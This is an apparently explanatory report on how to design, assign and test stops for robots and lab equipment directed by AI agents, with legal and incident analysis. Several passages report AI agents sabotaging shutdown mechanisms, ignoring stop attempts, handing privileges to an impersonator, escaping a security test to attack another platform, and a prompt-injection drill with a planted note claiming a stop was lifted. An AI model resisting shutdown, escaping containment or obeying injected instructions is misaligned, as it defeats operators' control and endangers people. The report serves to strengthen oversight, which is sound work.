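A person may need minutes to take over, and an immediate stop can cause harm of its own. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a sequence for robots that takes both problems into account. Their example is a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. If the robot loses its authority halfway through and stops, it may injure the patient or leave them hanging. The sequence has six steps:

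1. The robot loses its full authority and switches to a fallback mode with reduced capabilities.
2. It slows down and keeps only the autonomy it needs to reach a safe intermediate state.
3. It completes the current action as far as that state, for example by returning the patient to a supported position.
4. It asks a qualified operator to take over, and reports its condition and the reason.
5. If nobody takes over within a set time, it makes a category 1 or category 2 stop.
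6. A collision, excessive force or a sudden exit from the permitted area may require a category 0 stop at once, whatever the robot is doing.

The sequence works well for the arm pouring from a flask. The agent loses its authority, the arm turns the flask upright and sets it down, and a technician is called before the motors lose power.

It helps less in a case like the Cruise crash, where pulling over was the attempt to reach a safe intermediate state. Eide and Holt treat a collision as a reason for immediate action, but they do not make clear what that action should be. They write in one passage that a collision always triggers the whole sequence, but their sixth step allows an immediate category 0 stop. A robot that has trapped someone needs a specific rule, and neither passage provides one.

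Another problem is that the robot may have lost its authority because its AI misjudged its surroundings. If the same AI chooses where to set down the load, the third step is subject to the same fault. A separate, simpler controller could carry out the first three steps. In an existing approach of this kind, a proven backup replaces a high-performance controller. Eide and Holt describe that approach as complementary to theirs.

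Calling the operator at the start could also shorten the handover. If the robot needs three minutes to reach the intermediate state and the operator needs four to arrive, the handover takes seven minutes when the call is made in the fourth step, but only four when it is made at the start. Ending with a category 1 or 2 stop is also wrong for a chemical reactor, which needs an ordered shutdown.

Eide and Holt, whose company develops governance tools for autonomous systems, acknowledge that they have not tested the framework on real or simulated operations. They set no time limits for the steps. They also leave open whether withdrawing authority is a safety function that needs a reliability rating, which matters because the first five steps may never begin if the software that withdraws authority fails. The sequence is a useful list of decisions for a site to make, but a site could not yet adopt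 it as a procedure.

### Reset, restart and restored authority

After an override or a stop, three separate acts return the equipment to AI-directed operation. A reset releases the stop, a restart sets the equipment in motion, and restoring the AI's authority lets it choose commands again. Some equipment combines these acts, so a reset can put the AI back in control without anyone intending it.

Rubin Observatory's *AuxTel E-Stop Procedure* lists three places where people can trigger the auxiliary telescope's emergency stop, two on the first floor and one upstairs beside the dome. People can release the stop from either first-floor location, wherever it was triggered. The telescope can then move on a local or remote command. Someone downstairs could therefore release a stop that a colleague upstairs had pressed, and a remote program could move the telescope while the colleague was still next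 to it. *EN 60204-1* reduces this risk by requiring people to reset the stop at the device where it was triggered.

An interlock can also release equipment without a person resetting it. In *DC Function Block*, another thread on Emerson's forum, a contributor explains that a setting called "Reset Required" makes a device wait for a reset after an interlock shuts it down. With the setting off, the device leaves its locked state as soon as the interlock clears. If the AI's start command is still pending, closing a gate could start a motor.

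Before someone restores the AI's authority, they should deal with whatever has changed in the meantime:

1. Remove any bypasses and check that the interlocks are active again.
2. Delete commands that the AI sent before or during the override.
3. Have the AI read the current state of the equipment, including anything people moved or adjusted by hand.
4. Start from the present setpoint, so that the release does not cause a jump.

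Eide and Holt propose a slower return to automatic operation after a suspension. At first, a person confirms every consequential action before the AI's system carries it out. A supervised trial follows, then an audit of the cause and the repair. An AI that has lost its authorisation altogether must also pass certification again. Limits on the AI can tighten automatically, but only people can relax them, because unnecessary caution is easier to undo than an accident.

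This would be far too much for a technician who takes manual control for two minutes to straighten a rack. If every override led to an audit, people would hesitate to use it. Eide and Holt recognise this problem and warn that permanent suspensions would encourage operators to avoid detection. After a routine intervention, the technician who took control can give it back. After an unexplained fault, someone who understands the cause should decide whether to restore automatic operation. If the AI's commands created the hazard, the person or body responsible for approving its use should decide, and the AI should have no access to the controls that restore its authority.

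## Who must establish which stop applies

Whoever decides whether an AI may resume control of a machine needs to know what each stop at the site does. Somebody has to find that out before the first run. The case for giving this task to qualified people at the site has four steps:

1. The word "stop" does not determine what the equipment does.
2. Which effect is safe depends on the load, the process, the people nearby and the wiring.
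3. Neither the AI's developer nor the AI agent can observe all of these.
4. Someone who can observe them, and who has the competence and the power to decide, therefore has to establish which stop applies before AI-directed operation begins.

After a command named "stop", a Doosan arm can keep its torque, while a Beam Bots arm goes limp. These two examples are enough support for the first step, but the other steps need more.

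### A safe stop depends on its surroundings

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. As Perez recounts, the engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the lead locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure then leaked away. The train rolled down the slope and derailed in the town at about 1:15 am. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

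Shutting off the engine was the right stop for a burning locomotive, but it was unsafe for the train because the engineer had not set enough hand brakes, a problem unrelated to the fire.

Small changes in a laboratory can have similar effects. Suppose a technician fits a heavier gripper to the arm in the example cell, and its braking time rises from 0.3 to 0.45 seconds. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the light curtain then has to stand another 24 centimetres away. Other changes affect different stops:

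| Change at the site | Effect on the stop |
|---|---|
| An electrician moves the extraction fan to the bench's circuit | Cutting power to the bench now also stops the ventilation |
| A cleaner starts working in the room at night | Someone who doesn't know the cell may reach towards an arm that is only holding position |
| A second agent gets access to the chromatograph | Stopping the first agent no longer prevents new runs |
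| A chemist switches to a reaction that gives off heat | Stopping the pump and stirrer may now be more dangerous than letting them run |

None of these changes appears in the arm's manual or in the AI model.

### What the developer and the agent can't see

The developer of a general AI model may supply thousands of sites without visiting any of them. Algoryx, a Swedish company building AI models for heavy machines and robots, recognises a version of this problem. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Algoryx vill bygga grundmodeller för den fysiska världen*, fine-tuning such a model for safe and precise control requires data from real machines or very accurate simulations of the specific machines. Final responsibility for safe operation stays with the machines' makers and users. It is hard to see how a supplier could take responsibility for a fan circuit it has never seen, though suppliers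 also have an obvious interest in this arrangement.

An agent is closer to the equipment, but it has only the information its tools provide. Researchers at RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested agents in a simulated sawmill, where the agents monitored a timber-drying kiln, diagnosed faults and requested actions within preset limits. Elektroniktidningen reports that a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, and none of the AI models tested identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, but no alarm went off. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, said an agent's tools determine how good it is, by limiting what it can see, and how dangerous it is, by limiting what it can do.

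The published account doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so the trial doesn't provide a failure rate. It also doesn't compare the models with human operators, who can miss a slow drift too. An automatic trip that relied on the same sensor would have missed the drift.

People at a real kiln can use other evidence. If a load contains 20 tonnes of dry wood, each percentage point of moisture corresponds to 200 kilograms of water. If the sensor reads four points too high, the wood has lost 800 kilograms more water than the reading indicates. An operator could discover this by weighing sample boards, or might notice cracks in the timber. An agent could also detect the error if it had a measurement of the water leaving the kiln and knew what that measurement meant.

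RISE is working on this second requirement. Its researchers want industrial data to include descriptions of what each sensor measures, where it is, which unit it uses and which values are plausible. A reading of 50 °C can be normal in a kiln but a sign of a serious fault in a cooling system. Better descriptions would partly meet the requirement, provided someone at the site keeps them correct.

Even an agent that had found the fault would have needed to know what to stop. Turning off the kiln's heat, fans or humidity control would each leave the timber in a different condition. The best choice would depend on the wood and how far the drying had gone, and an unplanned stop could also hold up other parts of the sawmill.

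The site can't inspect the AI model. Perez points out that an airline doesn't build its aircraft but has its own engineers and flight data, whereas a company that uses an AI model depends largely on the provider's account of it. The site should therefore ask the developer how the agent handles refusals, time-outs and lost connections, and whether the model can change without notice.

### Local knowledge is necessary but not sufficient

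The decision has to come before operation because, as with an emergency stop, a person facing a hazard may have no time to weigh the consequences.

The decision-maker in the four steps doesn't have to be a site employee. A small laboratory may hire an outside engineer to inspect the cell and give them written authority to refuse its use. If nobody available understands both the arm and the solvent system, the cell isn't ready for AI-directed operation.

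People who know a site can still misjudge it. Perez describes a 2014 release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas. Control room alarms indicated high pressure, but the staff attributed them to a familiar problem with water in the pipes. Four workers died. Familiarity with the plant made the wrong explanation more convincing, which is a good reason to have a second person check the reasoning.

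### Standards and certified products

For some equipment, standards and certified products have largely settled which stop applies. The manufacturer of a centrifuge with a locking lid has already decided how the rotor stops and when the lid opens, so the site only has to confirm that the lock works and that staff use the machine as intended.

A certificate for a robot arm can't cover the flask in its gripper or the vapour around it. ISO 10218-2, revised in 2025, therefore deals with integrating robots into applications and cells, including their commissioning and operation. IEC 61511, the standard for automatic shutdown functions in process plants, requires a specification that defines the safe state of the process for each function. That state depends on what is in the vessel, so the standard can't define it.

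These standards leave even common design choices open. Perez notes that de-energise-to-trip circuits are the dominant practice in process plants but that IEC 61511 does not require them. So an engineer cannot tell from the standard alone whether a broken wire would close a given valve.

### An AI that reads the manuals

A capable AI could do much of the paperwork better than a hurried engineer. It could compare hundreds of pages of manuals, find contradictions such as the one about disconnecting the mains, and list every setting that affects a stop. It could also read the robot's current configuration if it had access.

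But manuals describe options and defaults, and the hazard may lie in an undocumented cable or a worn brake. More cameras and sensors would help, and the third step of the argument weakens as agents gain access to them. A site with complete and trustworthy records might one day need a person only for a short physical inspection.

Even then, if the agent misunderstands the solvent valve, the same mistake may affect both its commands and its description of the stop. Someone who approves the description without checking it independently has no way to catch the mistake.

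There is also some evidence that AI models can work against a stop. Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiments Perez reviews, ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, and some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. These situations were artificial. In a benchmark of more realistic scenarios by Chen and colleagues, resistance to shutdown was one of the least common misbehaviours, at about 16%. Neither figure predicts what an agent in a particular laboratory will do, but both support keeping the final decision about its stop outside its control.

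A sensible compromise is to let the AI draft the list of stops and have a person check it at the machine. A commentary in the National Law Review also explains that a US employer cannot hand its workplace-safety duties to a vendor or an algorithm, and recommends that people make the final decision to stop or restart work.

### Approval that becomes a formality

The best-supported objection is that approval takes time and people stop taking it seriously. Supervisors at the car-parts plant in Alabama ignored its written lockout procedures. In a study Perez cites, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded that the policies lend legitimacy to the algorithms by requiring a check that people cannot perform.

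An approver who has no real control can still get the blame. Elish and Hwang called such a person a "liability sponge". A technician who signs a form about the arm's stops without access to its settings is in much the same position.

A laboratory can keep the work manageable by fully reviewing only changes that affect the load, the process, the people, the wiring or the agent's access. If it makes 40 changes a month and a full review takes two hours, reviewing them all takes 80 hours. If it screens each change for five minutes and only five need a full review, the total falls to about 13 hours. The laboratory can also approve a range of work once, as the researcher in Toronto did with a campaign, and let the agent choose freely within it.

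The approver should be able to describe what still moves and what stays energised after each stop, and should be free to refuse approval without penalty. If the approver has never refused approval or asked for a correction, the employer should check whether anyone still examines the equipment during reviews.

A laboratory may lose days waiting for the right engineer's approval, and a full review would be a waste for a small enclosed instrument with no serious hazard. The effort should depend on what could happen if the stop did the wrong thing.

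### Dividing the work

No single person is likely to know everything that the decision requires, so the work has to be divided:

| Who | What they establish | What they can't settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | What each stop command does, the available settings, stopping times and remaining energy | Which settings the installer chose |
| Integrator | How the devices connect, which settings are active, and what each button controls | Whether the chemicals remain safe after a stop |
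| Process owner | The safe state of the material at each stage, and how long it can wait | How the robot and its drives behave |
| Safety engineer | Whether each stop protects people quickly and reliably enough | Whether staff follow the procedure at night |
| Operator | When to stop, and whether the procedure works in practice | Permanent changes to limits or safeguards |
| Employer | Who has the authority to decide, with enough time and competence to use it | The technical answers |
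| AI developer | How the agent behaves when a command fails or a connection drops | Which stop is safe at the site |

In a small laboratory, one person may have several of these roles. But a chemist with a deadline shouldn't be the only person who approves the stops for their own experiment, because a shorter review helps them finish on time.

People in these roles can also disagree about which stop applies. The process owner in the example cell may want the arm to keep its power so that it doesn't drop a flask, while the safety engineer wants the power off before anyone reaches in. They might agree that the arm should set the flask down and then lose power. If they can't agree, the employer must already have named someone to decide, and the agent should not run the cell until that person does.

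Many more people should be allowed to press a stop button than to decide what it does. The *Stop Work Procedure* (2025) of SLAC, a national accelerator laboratory in California, follows this principle for work in general. Any worker may stop work that poses an imminent danger, and the person doing the work must stop safely even if the hazard is only perceived. The area or building manager then makes sure the equipment is in a safe state.

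At SLAC, restarting takes more people than stopping. After a stop for imminent danger, the department or division head and safety staff must agree that the controls are adequate, an associate laboratory director authorises the restart, and the area or building manager grants a release. The process is simpler when the danger is not imminent.

A broad right to stop works only if people use it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of a station escalator near Boston. Perez describes how riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

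Perez proposes that equipment controlled by an AI agent have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. For the reactor described earlier, that control would have to start the ordered shutdown.

Commands sent as messages need more caution. Shapira and colleagues documented an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. A site can let anyone in the room pause the agent but require proof of identity to change its permissions or delete its records.

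### Duties under US law

OSHA has no regulations specific to the use of AI in safety programmes, according to the National Law Review, but its existing rules still apply. Lockout procedures, for example, must cover AI-controlled machinery.

For plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals, OSHA's process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, comes close to requiring what the four steps recommend. The operating procedures must state the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and make qualified operators responsible for it. The employer must also have a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, except replacements in kind. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis and its effect on safety, and anyone whose work it affects must be trained before start-up.

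Giving an AI control of a feed valve would seem to change such a plant's technology and procedures. Updating the AI model could change them too, which is a strong reason to prevent automatic updates. If a modification is significant enough to change the plant's process-safety information, the rule also requires a safety review before start-up.

California's rule for petroleum refineries, which the state adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, goes further on shutdown authority. According to Perez, employers must let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and must give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

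These rules don't apply to most laboratory benches. OSHA's process-safety rule generally covers flammable liquids only when at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) are in one location, far more than the solvent in the example cell. The employer's general duty to protect workers still applies there, but it doesn't specify who must approve the arm's stop.

### Duties under EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, places most of its duties on manufacturers. If a machine has to stop with its actuators still powered, the manufacturer must design it to monitor and maintain the stopped condition. Where machines work together, their stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running.

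A site can become a manufacturer under this regulation by making a substantial modification, which can be digital. The modification must be one that the original manufacturer did not plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Connecting an AI agent to a robot won't always meet this test, but a site that has to redesign the robot's safeguards because of the agent should get legal advice first. The regulation excludes machinery designed specifically for research and intended for temporary use in laboratories.

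Under Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must build it so that a person can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure and it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation using the system, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

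Perez criticises these provisions for leaving "safe state" undefined and for not specifying who may order a halt or on what evidence. The provider also writes the instructions that the deployer relies on to judge the system. The missing definition is partly unavoidable for physical equipment, since a law can't specify the safe state of every reactor. Article 26 at least requires the deployer to have competent people who could work out the safe state of its equipment.

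Most of these EU duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

| Rule | Main parties with duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's process-safety rule | Employers | Now |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers, including those who substantially modify a machine | From 20 January 2027 |
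| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for the high-risk uses it lists | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act may not classify an agent that runs a chromatograph as high-risk, and it excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The machinery rules partly overlap with the Act, so a site has to check which law governs its equipment.

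### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez studied incidents reported to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm involving AI. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the remaining 1,400. Removing incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

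In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 209 came from companies, regulators, courts or infrastructure providers, and the other 32 were technical cut-offs that acted in real time.

A protective stop that prevents an injury rarely makes the news, so it is unlikely to enter the database. The classification also doesn't count taking a system out of service after the harm is complete. When a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as having no stop. The high share of incidents without a stop therefore doesn't mean that stop mechanisms fail 80% of the time.

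In 632 incidents, a stop was possible but absent, and Perez examined whether legal authority or technical means were missing. For economic, societal and informational harm, it was mostly legal authority. For physical harm, the technical means were missing in 51 incidents and the legal authority in 13.

This comparison needs care. Perez presents it as exploratory because he did not plan it in advance. Of the 51 technical gaps, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, which mostly contributed to self-harm or gave harmful medical advice. The rest involved vehicles (15), robots (9) and other systems (9). The two AI models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents, and there is no measure of their agreement on whether the gap was legal or technical.

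Despite these limits, the result suggests that naming a responsible person is not enough for a robot, and that someone must also install a stop the person can use. Installing a stop isn't enough either, because in another 340 incidents one was available and nobody used it.

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, one California law, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Of these, only the EU law, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation.

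The survey covers rules whose main purpose is to govern AI and leaves out older fields such as vehicle law. Its count therefore excludes machinery rules that already require emergency stops, so a robot cell is subject to more binding stop requirements than the figure suggests. However, those requirements concern the machine, and most were in place before anyone connected an AI agent to one.

### What "kill switch" laws would leave to the site

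The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require AI developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures. The developer would have to preserve the model and its operating data, and could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

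California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Either proposal would have settled whether a developer must be able to turn its model off, and the federal bill would also settle who in government could order it to do so. Neither covers the equipment connected to the model, which would continue any work it had already accepted unless the site had arranged otherwise.

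The federal bill might not cover some laboratories. If a laboratory runs a downloaded model on its own server, the developer may have no way to stop the model.

A model can already become unavailable suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez explains that the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July. An agent that depended on one of these models could have been unavailable for up to 19 days, for reasons unrelated to the site or the agent.

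Governments can issue a broad stop order safely when they know what a safe stop looks like. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft in the air continue to their next planned landing, because the safe state for all of them was on the ground. An order that cut off an AI model would affect robot arms, kilns and reactors at once. Their safe states differ, so each site would need to have decided beforehand what its equipment should do when the commands stopped.

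## Testing the stop on site before AI-directed operation

A decision about which stop applies depends on manuals, drawings and people's memory of how they installed the equipment, and any of these can be wrong. Testing the stops on the actual equipment exposes such errors. The whole procedure has eight steps:

1. List every control that anyone calls stop, pause, abort or override, including software commands and automatic triggers.
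2. Trace each control to the part it acts on.
3. State the safe state for each hazard and how quickly the equipment must reach it.
4. Choose a stop that produces each safe state.
5. Test it under the worst conditions the AI could create.
6. Record the results, with the settings and software versions in force.
7. Name the people who may use each stop and the people who may reset it.
8. Approve AI-directed operation, approve it with limits, or refuse it.

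The third step comes before the fourth so that the team looks for a stop that fits the hazard, instead of assigning the hazard to the nearest button.

### Listing and tracing the controls

A list copied from a manual can include stops that don't exist yet. Rubin Observatory lists strong earthquakes as an automatic trigger for its auxiliary telescope's emergency stop, but says this trigger is not implemented. The control room has an emergency stop, but as of July 2025 it worked only for the main telescope. Someone there who saw the auxiliary telescope swinging towards a colleague could press that button and lose seconds waiting for it to work.

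Tracing a stop means following its wire or command to a motor, a valve or a program. At Rubin, the auxiliary telescope's emergency stop cuts power to the telescope and dome drives, but the instruments keep working and staff can still take images. Leaving the instrument on is reasonable for a camera but would be wrong for a leaking chromatograph.

Some commands reach the equipment without passing through the AI's software. Liu and colleagues report that near the end of the Toronto campaign, the sidecar rejected one of the agent's submissions because someone was operating the instrument directly in the vendor's software. Emptying the agent's queue would not have stopped that person's run.

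### A cause-and-effect table for the example cell

Process engineers often record what they have traced in a cause-and-effect table. Each row is a cause, such as a pressed button or a lost connection, and each column is a piece of equipment. The cell where they meet shows what the equipment must do. The required action can be to run rather than stop, as with the extraction fan during a leak.

In the table below, the arm's protective and emergency stops are category 1, and a spring closes the solvent valve if the valve loses power. The software E-STOP works like Toronto's but also holds the queue.

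| Cause | New jobs | Running injection and pump | Arm | Solvent valve | Extraction fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" typed to the agent | Allowed at the agent's next turn | Continue | Finishes its accepted move | Stays open | Runs |
| Software E-STOP | Blocked | Continue to the end of the run | Finishes its accepted move | Stays open | Runs |
| Abort command on the instrument PC | The next queued run can start | Stop | No effect | Stays open | Runs |
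| Light curtain or the robot's red button | Allowed on the chromatograph only | Continue | Brakes, then loses power | Stays open | Runs |
| Leak stop (button or vapour detector) | Blocked | Stop | Brakes, then loses power | Closes | Runs |
| Agent's network link lost | Blocked after 5 seconds | Continue to the end of the run | Finishes its accepted move, then holds position | Stays open | Runs |
| Mains power lost | Blocked until a person restarts the cell | Stop | Loses power; brakes hold it | Closes | Stops |

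A second table links each hazard to a stop. The time limits are examples, and a real site would derive its own.

| Hazard | Safe state | Time limit | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reaches towards the moving arm | The arm is at rest | 0.5 seconds after the beam breaks | Light curtain |
| The arm has trapped a hand | The arm has no power and a colleague can move it away | 30 seconds | The robot's red button, then the brake release |
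| Solvent leaks | The valve is closed, the pump and arm have no power, and the fan is running | 2 seconds after the alarm or button | Leak stop |
| The agent submits unsuitable runs | No further run starts | Before the next run | Software E-STOP |
| Someone repairs the cell | Every energy source is isolated and locked | Before work begins | None of these; the site's isolation procedure applies |

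### The software E-STOP fails the leak test

The software E-STOP is on every user's screen, but a laboratory can't rely on it for solvent leaks because solvent keeps flowing after someone presses it during a run. A technician can test this without flammable liquid by filling the solvent bottles with water and running the waste tube into a beaker on a balance. If the technician presses the E-STOP two minutes into a seven-minute run at Toronto's flow rate, the balance reading rises by another 3 grams while the screen shows the E-STOP as active.

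A leak between the valve and the pump has a worse result. The valve stays open, so the pressure in the line keeps pushing solvent out through the leak even after the run has ended. At 20 millilitres per minute, 100 millilitres escape in five minutes. If the solvent is acetonitrile and all of it evaporates, it produces about 46 litres of vapour, enough to bring 1.5 cubic metres of air to 3%, roughly the lowest concentration that can burn.

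Another stop therefore has to cover this hazard. The leak stop in the table is a button and a vapour detector connected directly to the valve, the pump's power supply and the arm's safety circuit. If the valve closes within a second and 2 metres of 3-millimetre tubing then drain, about 14 millilitres escape. The software E-STOP is still useful for preventing new runs.

The last row of the table also shows a gap. A power cut closes the valve and stops the pump, but it stops the fan too, so any solvent that has already leaked evaporates into still air. A 100-watt fan uses 50 watt-hours in half an hour, about what a laptop battery holds, so a small backup supply could keep it running that long.

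### Six conditions for the test

A stop that works on an idle machine can fail when the machine is busy. Testers should begin at low speed, with nobody inside the guards, water in the solvent line and a dummy load in the gripper, and then deliberately create each difficult condition.

| Condition | How to create it | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case load and speed | Fit the heaviest load, stretch out the arm and use the highest speed the agent can command | The slowest of ten stops is within the limit, and the brakes hold the load |
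| Running job | Start an injection and an arm move together | Every device does what the table requires |
| Full queue | Load 20 short blank runs | No further run starts, even after the reset |
| Agent still sending commands | Run a script that requests a move and an injection every second | Nothing starts during the stop or at the reset |
| Network lost | Unplug each link in turn | The equipment falls back in time, and the leak stop still works |
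| Power lost | Switch off the supply, then restore it | The load stays up, the valve closes, and nothing restarts |

The first condition depends on the slowest stop, not the average. Suppose nine stops of the arm take between 0.46 and 0.49 seconds and the tenth takes 0.53 seconds. The average is about 0.48 seconds, but the light curtain is far enough from the arm only for stops of up to 0.5 seconds. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the slowest stop requires the curtain to be about 5 centimetres farther away. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* makes the same point about software, where an average response time should not hide occasional delays beyond a safety deadline.

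When testers try the stop with a full queue, they have to keep watching for longer than the longest delay in the system. If a program retries every four minutes, a cell that stays inactive for two minutes hasn't passed the test.

A script that ignores every refusal is a better test of a stop than a well-behaved agent, and it produces the same commands each time. If an agent receives the message "stop" and ends its work, the test shows that the agent obeyed but not whether the barrier would hold if it carried on. Some agents do carry on. The America First Policy Institute recounts how an AI agent deleted the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence group, despite many attempts to stop it. She had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down.

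The testers also need to combine conditions that share a cause. For example, a power cut may switch off the network equipment, so the cell could lose its power and its connections at the same time. Testing all 15 pairs of the six conditions would take a long time, but only a few of the pairs are likely to occur.

### Measuring the equipment instead of the message

A "stopped" message may give the status of only the command or the agent, or it may stay on the screen after the connection has failed. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

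At Rubin, staff check the emergency stop by looking for a red light on the telescope mount's status page. The stop also has to cut power to the dome, which that light may not confirm. To test the stop, someone could send a small movement command to each drive from a safe place and check that nothing moves.

The measurements in the example cell don't require expensive equipment:

- For the arm, a phone camera that records 240 frames per second measures time to about 4 milliseconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the arm moves about 6 millimetres between frames. An ordinary 30-frame video would give steps of 5 centimetres.
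- For the pump, a balance that reads to 0.01 grams can show about one second of flow. The waste tube may drip briefly after the pump stops, while the pressure in the column falls.
- For the valve, a pressure or flow reading downstream shows whether it has closed. The state of its solenoid does not, as the jammed valves at Festus demonstrated.
- For the software, the device's own record shows which commands it accepted after the stop.

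Eurasia Review argues that an AI's own account can't establish that an intervention worked. It calls for records from the systems that grant permissions, carry out actions and register the effects, all protected from alteration by the AI. In the cell, these could be the laboratory server's log, the sidecar's log and the balance readings. Any disagreement between them would show where the stop failed.

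The measured time should cover the whole response, from detecting the problem to confirming that the stop has worked. Suppose a technician takes 60 seconds to notice a leak, 10 seconds to decide and one second to press the button, and the valve takes another second to close. At 20 millilitres per minute, about 24 millilitres escape before the valve closes. Halving the valve's closing time would reduce the leak by less than 0.2 millilitres, while a vapour detector that triggers the stop within 10 seconds would reduce it by about 20 millilitres.

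### The stand-down drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a test for AI agents called a stand-down drill. Someone tells the agents to stand down, and the organisation checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access its systems. Agents that work as a team take the drill together. Agents should have no access to systems until they pass.

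The proposal followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as research systems with reduced safeguards, so they aren't typical of laboratory agents. But tests of single agents would probably have missed this cooperation.

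Even without cooperation, large numbers make a complete stop harder. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 99.9% chance of stopping, the chance that all of them stopped would be:

0.999<sup>1,200</sup> ≈ 0.30

Communication between the agents could make this figure better or worse. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *When AI agents interact* also recommends evaluating interacting agents as one system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, warns that a system of individually safe agents isn't necessarily safe.

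Tsipursky describes a similar drill for network operators in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives an agent several harmless simulated changes, some of which wait in a queue, and then withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone else checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded each step.

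For the example cell, the drill could run as follows:

1. The team gives the agent blank injections and arm moves with an empty rack. One job has a ten-minute delay, and a second agent or a script holds another.
2. Someone withdraws permission while an injection and a move are in progress.
3. One person watches the equipment, and another reads the device records.
4. The team waits at least 15 minutes, so that the delayed job has time to start if it can.
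5. Someone tries the old credentials and confirms that the devices refuse them.
6. The team compares what happened with the cause-and-effect table.

Tsipursky's second test places a malicious instruction in a document the agent must read. In a laboratory, this could be a sample record with a false note that the safety officer has lifted the stop. The agent should treat the note as data, not as an instruction, and the devices should reject the agent's commands even if it acts on the note.

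The drill needs two changes for physical equipment. First, the agent must start with something harmless to control, because the drill can't test whether an agent has lost access if it never had any. Toronto's software has a suitable mode, which replaces only the instrument with a simulator and leaves the agent's tools and checks the same. Second, the equipment must do exactly what the table requires to pass, because "no longer doing anything" would be the wrong pass mark for a cell in which the fan must keep running.

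### What thirty successful tests prove

If a stop fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% for thirty tests gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095

A stop that fails almost one time in ten has a 5% chance of passing all thirty tests. Thirty successes therefore rule out failure probabilities above about 10% at 95% confidence. If the stop passes a larger number of tests, *n*, without failing, this limit is approximately 3/*n*.

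| Tests without a failure | Highest failure probability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that the failure probability is the same each time, and that the tests resemble real emergencies. The last assumption is often the weakest. Pressing the stop thirty times while an arm is idle shows little about whether it will stop an arm moving at full speed. If the team divides thirty tests equally among five conditions and analyzes each condition separately, six successes in a condition are still consistent with a failure probability of up to 39%.

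If one of the thirty tests fails, the limit rises to about 15%. The team should not dismiss the failure as a fluke, because it is more informative than any of the passes. They should find and repair the cause, then start counting again.

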